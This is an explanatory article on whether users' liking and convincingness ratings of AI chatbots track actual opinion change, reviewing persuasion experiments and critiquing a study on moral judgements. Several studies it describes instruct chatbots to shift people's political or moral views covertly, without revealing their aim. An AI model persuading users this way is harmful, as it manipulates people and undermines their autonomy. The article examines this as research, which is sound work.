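# AI chatbots and moral and political opinions: how liking and convincingness relate to actual persuasion

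## What liking, convincingness and opinion change measure

AI chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in text or speech. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that learns to produce replies from huge amounts of writing. People use them for information and advice, sometimes on political or moral questions. In many recent experiments, a chatbot argues for a position and participants state their opinion before and after. Participants often also say whether they enjoyed the conversation and whether the chatbot seemed persuasive. Testing whether these impressions indicate how far the chatbot influenced them requires clear definitions of liking, convincingness and opinion change.

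An experiment from July 2026 shows the usual procedure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed each of 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom one of 60 policy proposals, such as a flat rate of income tax. Participants rated their support on a slider from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support), and used two more sliders to rate whether the policy was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing that goal. Afterwards, participants set the same three sliders again before rating the chatbot.

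A hypothetical participant might answer a question about tax with 40 before the conversation and 55 after it, then rate the chatbot's warmth at 70 out of 100. The warmth rating measures what the participant thinks of the chatbot, not what they think about tax.

### Ratings of the chatbot

Liking is a user's rating of how pleasant, warm or enjoyable a chatbot was. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants answered the question "How do you feel about your conversation partner?" on a scale from very cold and negative (0) to very warm and positive (100). In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers conversations about health, money and policy, participants rated their agreement with "I enjoyed my conversation with the AI chatbot" on a five-point scale. These items differ slightly, since a person can feel warmly towards a chatbot and still find the conversation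 dull. The second study also asked whether the chatbot was helpful, knowledgeable and balanced, which measures something between liking it and finding it convincing.

Convincingness is a user's rating of how persuasive the chatbot or its arguments seemed. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which studied whether teaching people about AI changes how they respond to its persuasion, asked participants "Do you consider the agent you interacted with persuasive?" on a scale from very unpersuasive (1) to very persuasive (7). In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had people talk aloud with a chatbot about feminism and then asked them five questions about the conversation, including how persuasive it had seemed. People may rate a chatbot as persuasive without changing their opinion, because they already agreed with it or because they thought it argued well but still disagreed.

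Researchers who study advertisements and health campaigns call such ratings perceived message effectiveness, and what the ratings measure depends on how the question is worded. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance* asked readers of leaflets on exercise "Was the material convincing?" and whether it would help to convince their friends and family. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* asked smokers how much they agreed with "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke." So a score for effectiveness may be a judgment of a message's quality, a prediction about other people, or a person's own estimate of how the message affected them. Only the smokers' item comes close to a report of influence, and it relies on smokers knowing how the message affected them.

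### From opinion change to persuasive effect

Opinion change is the difference between a person's answer to an opinion question before and after a conversation. It is measured in percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one point on the 0–100 scale. The invented participant who went from 40 to 55 changed by 15 percentage points, which is a rise of 37.5 per cent because the starting value was 40. An average change of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 and the rest not at all, so it does not mean that one person in ten switched sides. When the outcome is an action, a change in percentage points is a change in the share of people who take that action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise of 19.7 points in petition signing, or about 20 more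 signatures for every 100 participants.

Experiments measure opinions on different scales. Some use 0–100, Frantzi and colleagues used eleven points, and moral psychologists often use seven or nine. To compare results, researchers divide a difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread around their average. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the SD was about 26 points before the conversation and 27 after it. After the conversation, people who had been told in advance that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion scored 6.77 points lower than people who had not been told, adjusting for each person's starting opinion. Dividing 6.77 by 27 gives 0.25 SD. A drawback of this unit is that the SD is smaller among people whose opinions are close together, so the same 6.77 points would appear as a larger effect.

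Opinion change by itself does not show that the chatbot caused it. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the issue, or because they don't put the slider in exactly the same place. Studies therefore need a comparison group to measure the chatbot's effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the average opinion after the conversation in the group the chatbot tried to persuade, minus the average at the same point in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

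Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at an average of 50. The persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 52:

persuasive effect = 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points

The persuaded group's opinions changed by 12 points, but they would probably have changed by 2 points without any persuasion. The estimated effect is therefore 10 points, or 0.4 standard deviations if one standard deviation is 25 points. Several large political experiments have found effects of roughly 10 points. Analysts also adjust for each person's starting opinion, which makes the estimate more precise.

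The subtraction is fair only if the two groups were alike at the start, so a computer randomly assigns participants to the persuasive chatbot or the comparison group. If participants chose for themselves, people who enjoy political argument might all end up in the same group. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in age, party, stubbornness or any other trait, measured or not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's three randomly assigned groups began with average support of 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3, about as close as one would expect.

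What the control group does between the two rounds of opinion questions also matters. In an active control, participants also talk with a chatbot, but about an unrelated topic. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. Both groups then spend time typing to a machine and answer the opinion questions twice, so the difference between them is the attempt at persuasion. Participants in an active control can also rate their chatbot. Frantzi and colleagues instead had their control group record a short spoken statement of their own views. This controls for the possibility that putting an opinion into words is enough to shift it, but the measured effect still includes any influence of talking with a machine.

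Some control groups are also exposed to persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the control group talked with the same persuasive chatbot as everyone else but received no notice about it. The group's average shift of 12.6 points is therefore an opinion change, not a persuasive effect. The experiment can show how a notice affects persuasion, but calculating a persuasive effect would require a comparison group that wasn't exposed to persuasion.

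Researchers can measure opinion change for each person, but they can estimate a persuasive effect only for groups, because they cannot observe the same person both with and without the conversation. If a participant's opinion moves by 15 points, no one can tell how many of those points the chatbot caused. Any study that compares a person's rating with that same person's movement is therefore using opinion change rather than a persuasive effect.

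### What "ratings predict influence" can mean

The statement that ratings predict influence can mean that, among people who talk with the same chatbot, those who rate it higher change their opinions more. It can also mean that chatbots with higher average ratings persuade people more, or that altering a chatbot so that users rate it higher will make it more persuasive. All three claims could be true, but none follows from the others.

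An invented example shows how these measures can differ. Users are randomly assigned to chatbot A or chatbot B. Each row of the table represents 100 users, who rate how much they like the chatbot from 1 to 9. All the groups start with the same average opinion, and a control group's opinions do not change, so the average opinion change equals the persuasive effect.

| Invented data | Liking (1–9) | Opinion change (points) |
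|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, cooler users | 7 | 0 |
| Chatbot A, warmer users | 9 | 4 |
| Chatbot B, cooler users | 4 | 8 |
| Chatbot B, warmer users | 6 | 12 |

Among A's users, two more points of liking go with four more points of opinion change, and exactly the same holds among B's. A researcher who had studied either chatbot alone would report that liking predicts opinion change perfectly. But A has an average liking of 8 and moves people by 2 points, while B has an average of 5 and moves them by 10. Anyone who picked out the more persuasive chatbot by its ratings would pick the wrong one. A third researcher, who threw all 400 users together without noting which chatbot they had met, would find a correlation of about −0.5. (A correlation runs from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, through 0 to 1, where they rise together.)

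Such data could easily arise. Chatbot A might agree with most of what people say, while chatbot B confronts them with facts they had not heard. Within each group, users who are open-minded about the topic might both enjoy the conversation more and change their opinions more.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate it with a simplified version of admissions to graduate school at Berkeley. One faculty accepts 97 per cent of women and 91 per cent of men, and the other accepts 33 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. Yet the school as a whole accepts 84 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women, because more of the women apply to the faculty that rejects most applicants. They argue that the danger is greatest when someone draws a conclusion about one level, such as individuals,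 from data about another, such as whole populations. It is hard to say how often the paradox occurs, but they cite a simulation in which 1.67 per cent of randomly generated tables showed a complete reversal. Chatbot ratings can mislead even without a complete reversal. If liking tracks opinion change closely among the users of each chatbot but hardly at all from one chatbot to the next, ratings are useless for ranking chatbots by how much they change opinions.

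The claim about users and the claim about chatbots also require different amounts of data. If thousands of people talk with one chatbot, they supply thousands of pairs of ratings and opinion changes, but in a comparison of chatbots, each chatbot or set of instructions counts only once. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had 8,000 responses in the first of their two petition experiments but only 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation to compare. Across those 15, the average amount that participants said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing it, which on 15 cases is indistinguishable from zero. These ratings measured learning rather than liking or convincingness, but the calculation for those would be the same, and they too could correlate with one outcome but not another.

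A correlation between ratings of a chatbot and opinion change can't show whether one causes the other. Experiments usually assign the conversation at random, but not the rating, and whatever leads people to like the chatbot may also make them easier or harder to persuade. Participants also typically rate the chatbot after answering the opinion questions for the second time, so a person who has just noticed a change of mind may conclude that the arguments must have been good. In a fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants rated the AI above professional canvassers on all fourteen items about persuasion techniques, and the researchers suspected that such uniform scores partly reflected "a general sense of having been convinced." To test whether liking causes persuasion, an experimenter has to assign people at random to a more or a less likeable version of the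 same chatbot and compare their opinions afterwards. The table of A and B can't predict the result, because a friendlier B might keep its facts and persuade even better, or it might drop the facts that made it persuasive.

### Who relies on such ratings

Outside experiments, people don't record their opinions before using a chatbot, so those who later wonder whether it swayed them have to rely mostly on their impression of the conversation. If that impression is a poor guide, "I wasn't convinced" is weak evidence that their opinion didn't change.

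Developers can easily collect ratings from users, but measuring opinion change requires a study designed to do so. In the invented example, a company that treated high convincingness or unusual warmth as a warning sign of undue influence would investigate A but not B.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that 53 participants gave similar ratings for likeability and convincingness to a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgements and to one that made small talk. The researchers took this as a sign that participants had not noticed the influence. This assumes that people who notice a chatbot's influence will rate it lower or higher.

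Other research uses the rating itself as the outcome. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a pop-up warning weakens political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. They concluded that it does not, based on readers' ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, on a scale that included the item "Overall, I like this ad." They acknowledge the objection that a correlation among individuals need not hold among messages. In response, they cite, among other work, a trial in which vaping-prevention advertisements that viewers found more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later. That trial is a reason to take ratings seriously for health advertisements, but it is weaker support for using them to judge a chatbot that argues about tax.

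Ratings of this kind also appear in summaries of the field. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled twelve estimates of how AI compares with human persuaders. Ten are based on attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and two, both about pro-vaccination messages, are based on perceived message effectiveness. They used ratings only when a study had no measure closer to belief change, and they warn that such ratings may overstate persuasive success. If ratings do not rise and fall with opinion change, the pooled figure mixes how persuasive people think a message is with how much it persuades them.

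## What research on human communicators found

Psychologists studied whether likeable people are more persuasive long before they could study this in chatbots. Likeable people might be more persuasive for two everyday reasons that are unrelated to the quality of their arguments. People tend to like others who resemble them, so they may assume that someone they like shares their values and has reached a sensible view. Disagreeing with a pleasant person is also uncomfortable. The two main theories of persuasion treat liking largely as something people rely on when they aren't examining the arguments closely.

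### Two models of when liking matters

The heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed around 1980, describes two ways people decide whether to accept a message's conclusion. In systematic processing, they read the arguments and judge whether the arguments support it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain that this takes effort, so people do it only if they have enough time and knowledge to think about the issue and also want to. In heuristic processing, which is easier, they notice something simple about the speaker or the situation and apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right" or "I usually agree with people I like." The rule gives them an answer even if they have barely taken in the arguments.

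Rules of thumb save effort but are less reliable, because they sometimes lead people to accept a conclusion they would have rejected after reading the arguments. According to the model, people make the effort to weigh the arguments when the issue matters to them or when they expect to defend their opinion. As people have more reason to think, liking should therefore have less effect and the arguments should have more. People can also rely on rules of thumb while weighing the arguments. A friendly speaker may still sway someone who has read every argument if the arguments are weak or conflict with each other.

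Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model at about the same time. "Elaboration" is their term for thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are motivated and able to do so take the central route. The arguments prompt favourable or unfavourable thoughts, and the balance between them determines whether the person's attitude changes and in which direction. A weak argument can therefore move an attentive reader away from the position it supports. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and respond to cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or fame. In *Central and Peripheral Routes*, Petty and Cacioppo note that their distinction has much in common with Chaiken's. In their model, though, liking can be more than a shortcut, because a likeable speaker may get a half-interested audience to pay attention. That attention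 makes good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so.

A 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman found the predicted pattern for a speaker's status. As Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion* summarises it, strong arguments persuaded motivated students more than weak arguments did, whether the source was a Princeton professor or a high-school student. Unmotivated students found the professor more persuasive, regardless of how strong the arguments were.

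Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) questioned whether there are two routes. They argued that people weigh a speaker's qualities and arguments in the same way, as evidence for a conclusion. In their view, people seemed to rely on cues when making little effort because experimenters had usually made the cues short and simple and the arguments long. If they are right, even someone thinking hard might treat a speaker's manner as a reason to believe what the speaker says.

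### Chaiken's experiments on liking

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the prediction on 183 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each read an interview in which a male university administrator either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six arguments for a position students tended to oppose. For some students, the position was that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, and for others, that the university should have three terms a year instead of two. About half the students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. The rest expected to discuss the other topic.

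After reading, the students marked their agreement on a 15-point scale. Chaiken compared their answers with the average answer of students who had read about the other topic, so the figures in this table measure persuasion.

| Persuasive effect (points on a 15-point scale) | Likeable, six arguments | Likeable, two arguments | Unlikeable, six arguments | Unlikeable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
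| Expected to discuss the topic | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Did not expect to discuss it | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who did not expect to discuss the topic, the likeable administrator had an average effect of 2.59 points and the unlikeable one 1.18. Among those who did, the averages were 2.48 and 1.88, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of arguments had a reliable effect only among students who expected a discussion.

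The experiment gives only weak evidence for the model's prediction that liking matters more when people think less. The likeable administrator was more persuasive than the unlikeable one by 1.41 points in one group and 0.60 in the other, but a difference that large between the groups would arise by chance about one time in four even if liking mattered equally in both. The experiment gives firmer evidence that, across all the students, the likeable administrator was about one point more persuasive than the unlikeable one, and six arguments were about 1.2 points more persuasive than two.

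The students also rated the administrator on twelve qualities, including warmth, likeability and competence. These ratings are the experiment's closest equivalent to a user's ratings of a chatbot. Most had a low, non-significant correlation with the students' opinions. The exception was perceived expertise, which correlated at 0.25 among students who expected a discussion and 0.29 among the others. These correlations do not directly measure a link with opinion change, because the students gave their opinions only after reading. A student who already favoured three terms might have thought the administrator was an expert because he or she supported them too.

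Students found the administrator who insulted undergraduates less likeable, but also less expert, less trustworthy, less sincere and more biased. Chaiken therefore warned against attributing the whole effect to liking, and suggested that any rule of thumb the students used was probably about expertise.

About ten days later, an interviewer phoned the students and asked for their opinions again, under the pretext of a campus survey. The likeable administrator's effect had fallen from 2.59 points to 1.65 among students who had not expected a discussion, but it had not fallen among those who had (2.48 to 2.78). This fits the idea that people keep an opinion longer when they have thought about the reasons for it.

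Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, tested liking against the number of arguments. Some students got one argument for the three-term year from an administrator who had praised the university, and the others got five from one who had insulted it. When students believed the change would not come until 1985, the likeable administrator's single argument was more persuasive, by 4.68 points to 2.18. When they believed it might come in 1981, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive, by 3.73 to 2.78, but that gap could have been chance. This time the difference between the two date groups was statistically significant. But liking and the number of arguments always varied together, so the result can't show whether the nearer date made liking matter less or the arguments matter more.

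### When a disliked communicator persuades more

Some experiments in the 1960s found the reverse. Smith (1961) tried to change Army personnel's attitudes towards unusual foods, and Philip Zimbardo and colleagues published a well-known version in 1965. According to Florida International University's summary of the 1965 study, *On Eating Fried Grasshoppers*, Army reservists first rated various foods on a nine-point scale. A communicator then explained why a mobile army needed to eat survival foods. When an assistant mistakenly brought eels instead of grasshoppers, the communicator treated him either pleasantly or unpleasantly. Each reservist was then given a plate of fried grasshoppers and asked to try at least one, and some were offered 50 cents to do so.

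About half the men ate a grasshopper, whichever communicator they had met. But attitudes towards grasshoppers improved more among men who had met the unpleasant communicator, especially if they were offered no money. Changing Minds, a website about persuasion techniques, cites both Smith and Zimbardo for the finding that people liked eating grasshoppers more after a brusque request than after a polite one.

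Zimbardo explained the result with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs and may change a belief to remove the discomfort. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* describes the best-known test, which Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants spent an hour on tedious tasks such as turning pegs, and the researchers then paid some of them to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. Those who received 20 dollars later rated their enjoyment at −0.50 on a scale from −5 to 5, about the same as people who had not lied (−0.45). Those who received one dollar rated it at +1.35. One dollar, unlike 20, was not a good enough reason to lie, so those participants could feel better by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable. In the same way, a man who ate a grasshopper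 for someone pleasant could say that he did it as a favour, but a man who ate one for someone rude had no such excuse and might conclude that grasshoppers weren't so bad.

This explanation applies only when people have freely done something they find hard to justify, and reading an argument is rarely like that. The men in the grasshopper experiment also chose whether to eat, so a comparison of only those who ate is no longer randomized. The men who ate for the rude communicator may have differed from those who ate for the friendly one, even though similar numbers ate for each.

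People may also change what they say without changing what they think. In *Opinion conformity as an impression management tactic*, Forsyth, Schlenker and Freed had 96 people taste unpleasant liquids. Those given little justification rated the liquids tastier, as dissonance theory predicts. But women in that group also rated the task more favourably if an interviewer had just said something positive about it. Some of the apparent change in attitude may therefore have been an attempt to make a good impression.

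*On the effectiveness of deviant- and conventional-appearing communicators* reports a related field experiment on a political question. At home, 120 householders heard a campaigner argue against their view on whether to tax sales or income. The speech was always the same, but the campaigner dressed either conventionally or in a way that people at the time considered deviant. The unconventionally dressed campaigner changed attitudes more. For the householders, the hard-to-justify act was choosing to listen to someone they disagreed with. Someone who voluntarily opens a conversation with an unpleasant political chatbot might be in a similar position. A paid participant in an experiment has a ready reason for listening, so dissonance should play a smaller part.

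### Whether convincing messages change minds

Research on convincingness comes mostly from health campaigns, where designers often show people several draft messages and choose the one with the highest ratings. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), by Dillard, Weber and Vail, pooled 40 estimates of the correlation between these ratings and outcomes such as attitudes and intentions. The average correlation was 0.41, which means that ratings accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in outcomes. That is a sizeable relationship for this kind of research. Dillard, Weber and Vail saw it as support for using ratings to develop campaigns, though they left open whether the ratings were biased and whether they influenced the outcomes or the other way round.

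In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard, Lijiang Shen and Vail fitted statistical models to data on messages that use fear. The results favoured the view that finding a message effective leads to persuasion. However, two of their data sets recorded ratings and outcomes at the same time. Such data can fit one causal order better than the other, but they can't rule out a third factor that drives both.

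In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe studied a question closer to the one campaign designers face, which is how often the message people rate as more persuasive actually persuades more. Across 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message persuaded more 58 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. In 35 studies where messages could be ranked by both rated and actual persuasiveness, the average correlation between the two rankings was about −0.05, or effectively zero.

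Both findings can be right because they compare different things. The 0.41 describes differences between people. A smoker who already plans to quit is likely to find an anti-smoking advertisement more convincing than a committed smoker would, and is also more likely to quit. Ratings and quitting would then be correlated even if the advertisement had no effect. Many studies fit this explanation. For example, smokers who already want to quit rate anti-smoking advertisements more highly, and people who have had the HPV vaccine rate messages promoting it more highly than people who haven't.

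As with the invented chatbots A and B, a correlation among people can't show which message to choose, because that requires comparing the messages. If one of two advertisements is better filmed, everyone may rate it higher even if it doesn't persuade any more people to quit.

Messages also tend to differ little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the opposing side. On average, the choice made little difference to how persuasive the message was. When two messages are almost equally persuasive, people using even a reasonably good rating scale will often rate the less persuasive one higher.

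In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a paper on COVID-19, people rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher for persuasiveness than a control message. The researchers then showed four messages to separate groups. All four increased people's intentions to follow public health guidance compared with no message, but over three studies, none consistently did better than a standard public health message. The later tests did not confirm the differences between messages that the ratings had suggested.

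### The defence of ratings

Health-campaign researchers have defended perceived message effectiveness against O'Keefe's criticism. Seth Noar and colleagues pooled six studies that followed people after they saw messages about tobacco. People who rated the messages as more effective later had stronger intentions to quit, with an average correlation of 0.26, and were more likely to take steps towards quitting, with a correlation of 0.20. The studies measured these outcomes after the ratings, so the ratings can't simply have been a reaction to them. But smokers who were already planning to quit may have rated the messages as more effective, and the studies don't rule out that explanation.

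A stronger argument for using ratings is that some questions may predict persuasion better than others. O'Keefe's review combined many different questions, and Noar and others objected that the studies varied too much in their measures and designs to support a single conclusion. Dillard and colleagues had found in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* that people judge a message's overall impact and its particular qualities somewhat separately, although the two judgements are closely related. Asking whether a message would discourage the respondent from smoking might therefore predict its effect better than asking whether it was well argued. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, used a randomised trial to follow ratings and outcomes over time. Such trials can improve the evidence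 on how the two are related, but showing that ratings are useful for choosing between messages still requires comparing several messages on both measures.

Other researchers point to successful public health campaigns that used ratings in their planning. These examples show that a campaign can succeed when it chooses messages by their ratings, but not that the rejected messages would have done worse.

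Message designers can also test persuasion without relying on ratings or waiting to see how people behave. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that messages' relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour were very similar. Designers can therefore learn a good deal by showing different messages to different groups and measuring each group's attitudes afterwards. This measures actual persuasion, though it takes more people than asking for ratings.

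### Whether professionals can tell

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political practitioners and members of the public to predict which of 172 written messages produced by practitioners would be more persuasive. They compared the predictions with the messages' measured effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public, according to a news release about the study, AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Joshua Kalla concluded that people who write political messages for a living have "fairly poor intuitions" about what works.

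Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes to masks and likelihood of wearing them. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the predictions correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the messages' effects. The study tested only seven messages on one topic, compared with Broockman and colleagues' 172, so it is weaker evidence about whether expertise helps in politics generally.

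Many political campaigns now test their advertisements in experiments rather than relying on intuition alone. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Campaigns would have little reason to pay for such tests if staff could reliably identify the best advertisement by watching it.

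### What to expect of a chatbot

The dual-process models suggest that liking should matter little in a typical political experiment with a chatbot. Participants discuss one issue for several minutes and know that someone wants their opinion, so they have some reason to think about the issue, and the chatbot can supply plenty of arguments. Later experiments find that information plays a large part in chatbot persuasion. Liking should matter more when a user pays little attention, for example when a political remark appears in an answer about something else. Any effect of liking may also fade faster than an effect of arguments, although Chaiken's experiment provides only limited evidence for this.

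Among people who use the same chatbot, those who find it more convincing will probably change their opinions more, as with the health messages. That would not show that the ratings can identify which of two chatbots is more persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a 2025 study of political messages written by AI, similarly notes that people who view a message favourably are often more persuaded by it, but that making a message more appealing does not necessarily make it more persuasive.

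Ratings may still distinguish between chatbots better than between health messages. Two leaflets on smoking usually make similar cases, while one chatbot may argue hard for a policy and another may only make small talk. Ratings could pick up a difference that large even if they can't separate two chatbots that both argue well. Ratings of expertise may also be more informative than ratings of warmth, since perceived expertise was the only impression of the administrator clearly associated with the opinions of Chaiken's students.

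## A laboratory experiment on moral judgement

In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants' moral judgements shifted after they talked with a persuasive chatbot, but not after small talk with another chatbot. Participants gave the two chatbots similar ratings, and the researchers concluded that AI can change people's moral values without their noticing. The evidence that the persuasive chatbot changed people's judgements is stronger than the evidence that they didn't notice.

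### How the experiment worked

The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, completed eight rounds in a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. In each round they read one sentence about someone behaving badly, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved on a similar scale. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies as text, and rated the behaviour again. At the end of the round they rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing they found it, also out of 9. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight behaviours again.

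In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario with the hidden aim of shifting the participant's immorality rating. It tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, and it chose a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. To make the behaviour seem worse, it brought up things such as foreseeable harm or alternatives the person had ignored. To make it seem better, it brought up motives, pressure and the chance to put things right. It was instructed to do this through questions and comparisons and never to reveal which way it was pushing.

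In the other four rounds, participants rated a scenario, talked with a neutral chatbot about a topic such as whether they preferred dogs or cats, and then rated the scenario again. Both chatbots ran on ByteDance's Doubao language model. Every participant talked with both chatbots, so the comparison does not depend on two groups of people being alike, and a fairly small sample is enough to detect a moderate effect.

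The neutral conversations are an active control, but people who talked about cats did not spend those five minutes thinking about the manager or the teacher. If discussing a case with anyone makes people's judgements more moderate, the experiment cannot distinguish that effect from the chatbot's persuasion. A third chatbot that discussed the scenarios without favouring either side would have separated the two effects.

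### How far judgements moved

Of the 47 people who completed the follow-up, 26 had given a rating below 5 to at least one scenario they discussed with the persuasive chatbot. Their average rating for those scenarios rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. All 47 had given a rating above 5 to at least one scenario they discussed with that chatbot, and the average for those scenarios fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. If the nine-point scale were converted to a 0–100 scale, the changes straight after the conversation would be about 16 points towards strictness and 6 towards leniency.

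These figures are changes in opinion, so a rough estimate of the persuasive effect requires subtracting the change in the control scenarios. Among the 47, control ratings fell from 5.58 to 5.55 immediately after the conversation and to 5.38 two weeks later. The fall towards leniency was therefore 0.47 points larger than the fall in control ratings at both times (0.50 against 0.03, then 0.67 against 0.20).

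Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings straight after the conversation and those at follow-up, but they say in their summary that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. That claim rests on the effect sizes they print, which appear to be wrong.

They report effects in standard deviations, as Cohen's d. For changes within the same people, one common version divides the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. It can be recovered from a t-value, the usual test statistic for such comparisons, by dividing by the square root of the number of people:

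d = t ÷ √n

The values printed as d appear to be standard deviations. For the shift towards strictness, the average change was 1.25 points and the printed d is 1.576. If 1.576 is the standard deviation, then t = 1.25 ÷ (1.576 ÷ √26) = 4.04. After correction for three comparisons, this gives the reported p-value of 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference.) The figures for the other shifts fit the same explanation.

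| Shift in immorality ratings | People | Average change | Printed d | Change ÷ SD of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, after the conversation | 26 | +1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter, two weeks later | 26 | +1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| More lenient, after the conversation | 47 | −0.50 | 0.826 | 0.61 |
| More lenient, two weeks later | 47 | −0.67 | 1.052 | 0.64 |

The recalculated effects are still sizeable, but they do not grow. The standard deviations were larger after two weeks because people's changes varied more.

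Punishment ratings moved less. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.23 before the conversation to 3.94 straight after it and 4.25 at the two-week follow-up, but only the rise from the first rating to the follow-up was statistically significant. When it argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not change significantly. A combined measure of movement in the chatbot's direction favoured the persuasive chatbot straight after the conversation (p = 0.026) but not two weeks later (p = 0.624). Teng and colleagues note that they instructed the chatbot only about immorality, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate step from judging an act wrong. Still, if people's underlying values had changed, one might expect them to punish differently too. The results fit a narrower change, in which people rated particular acts as somewhat more or less immoral.

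### Regression to the mean

The chatbot almost always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and high and low ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion. A rating partly reflects a person's settled view and partly the mood or attention of the moment. Someone who gives an 8 may usually think 7 and have been feeling severe. A group chosen for its high first ratings will contain many such people, so its average will probably be lower the next time. This is regression to the mean, and its expected size follows from a simple formula:

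expected retest = mean + r × (first rating − mean)

Here r is the correlation between first and second ratings when nothing happens in between. If r is 1, people keep exactly the same positions relative to each other and there is no regression to the mean. If r is 0, the first rating doesn't help predict the second, so everyone's expected second rating is the mean.

First ratings in the experiment averaged about 6. With an assumed correlation of 0.7 between first and second ratings, a group that starts at 3.19 should average 6 + 0.7 × (3.19 − 6) = 4.03 the second time, and a group that starts at 7.48 should average 6 + 0.7 × (7.48 − 6) = 7.04. On these assumptions, regression to the mean alone would raise the lower group by 0.84 points, about two thirds of the observed 1.25, and reduce the higher group by 0.44 points, nearly all of the observed 0.50.

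The assumed r is realistic for ratings made a week apart. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which one person would die so that five could live, and asked them again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66 overall and 0.55 to 0.74 for individual dilemmas. About half of all ratings changed. But when ratings are only five minutes apart, people can remember the number they gave, so r is probably higher and regression to the mean is weaker.

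| Assumed r | Expected second rating, starting at 3.19 | Expected second rating, starting at 7.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 4.03 | 7.04 |
| 0.66 | 4.15 | 6.98 |
| Observed after the conversation | 4.44 | 6.98 |
| Observed two weeks later | 4.67 | 6.81 |

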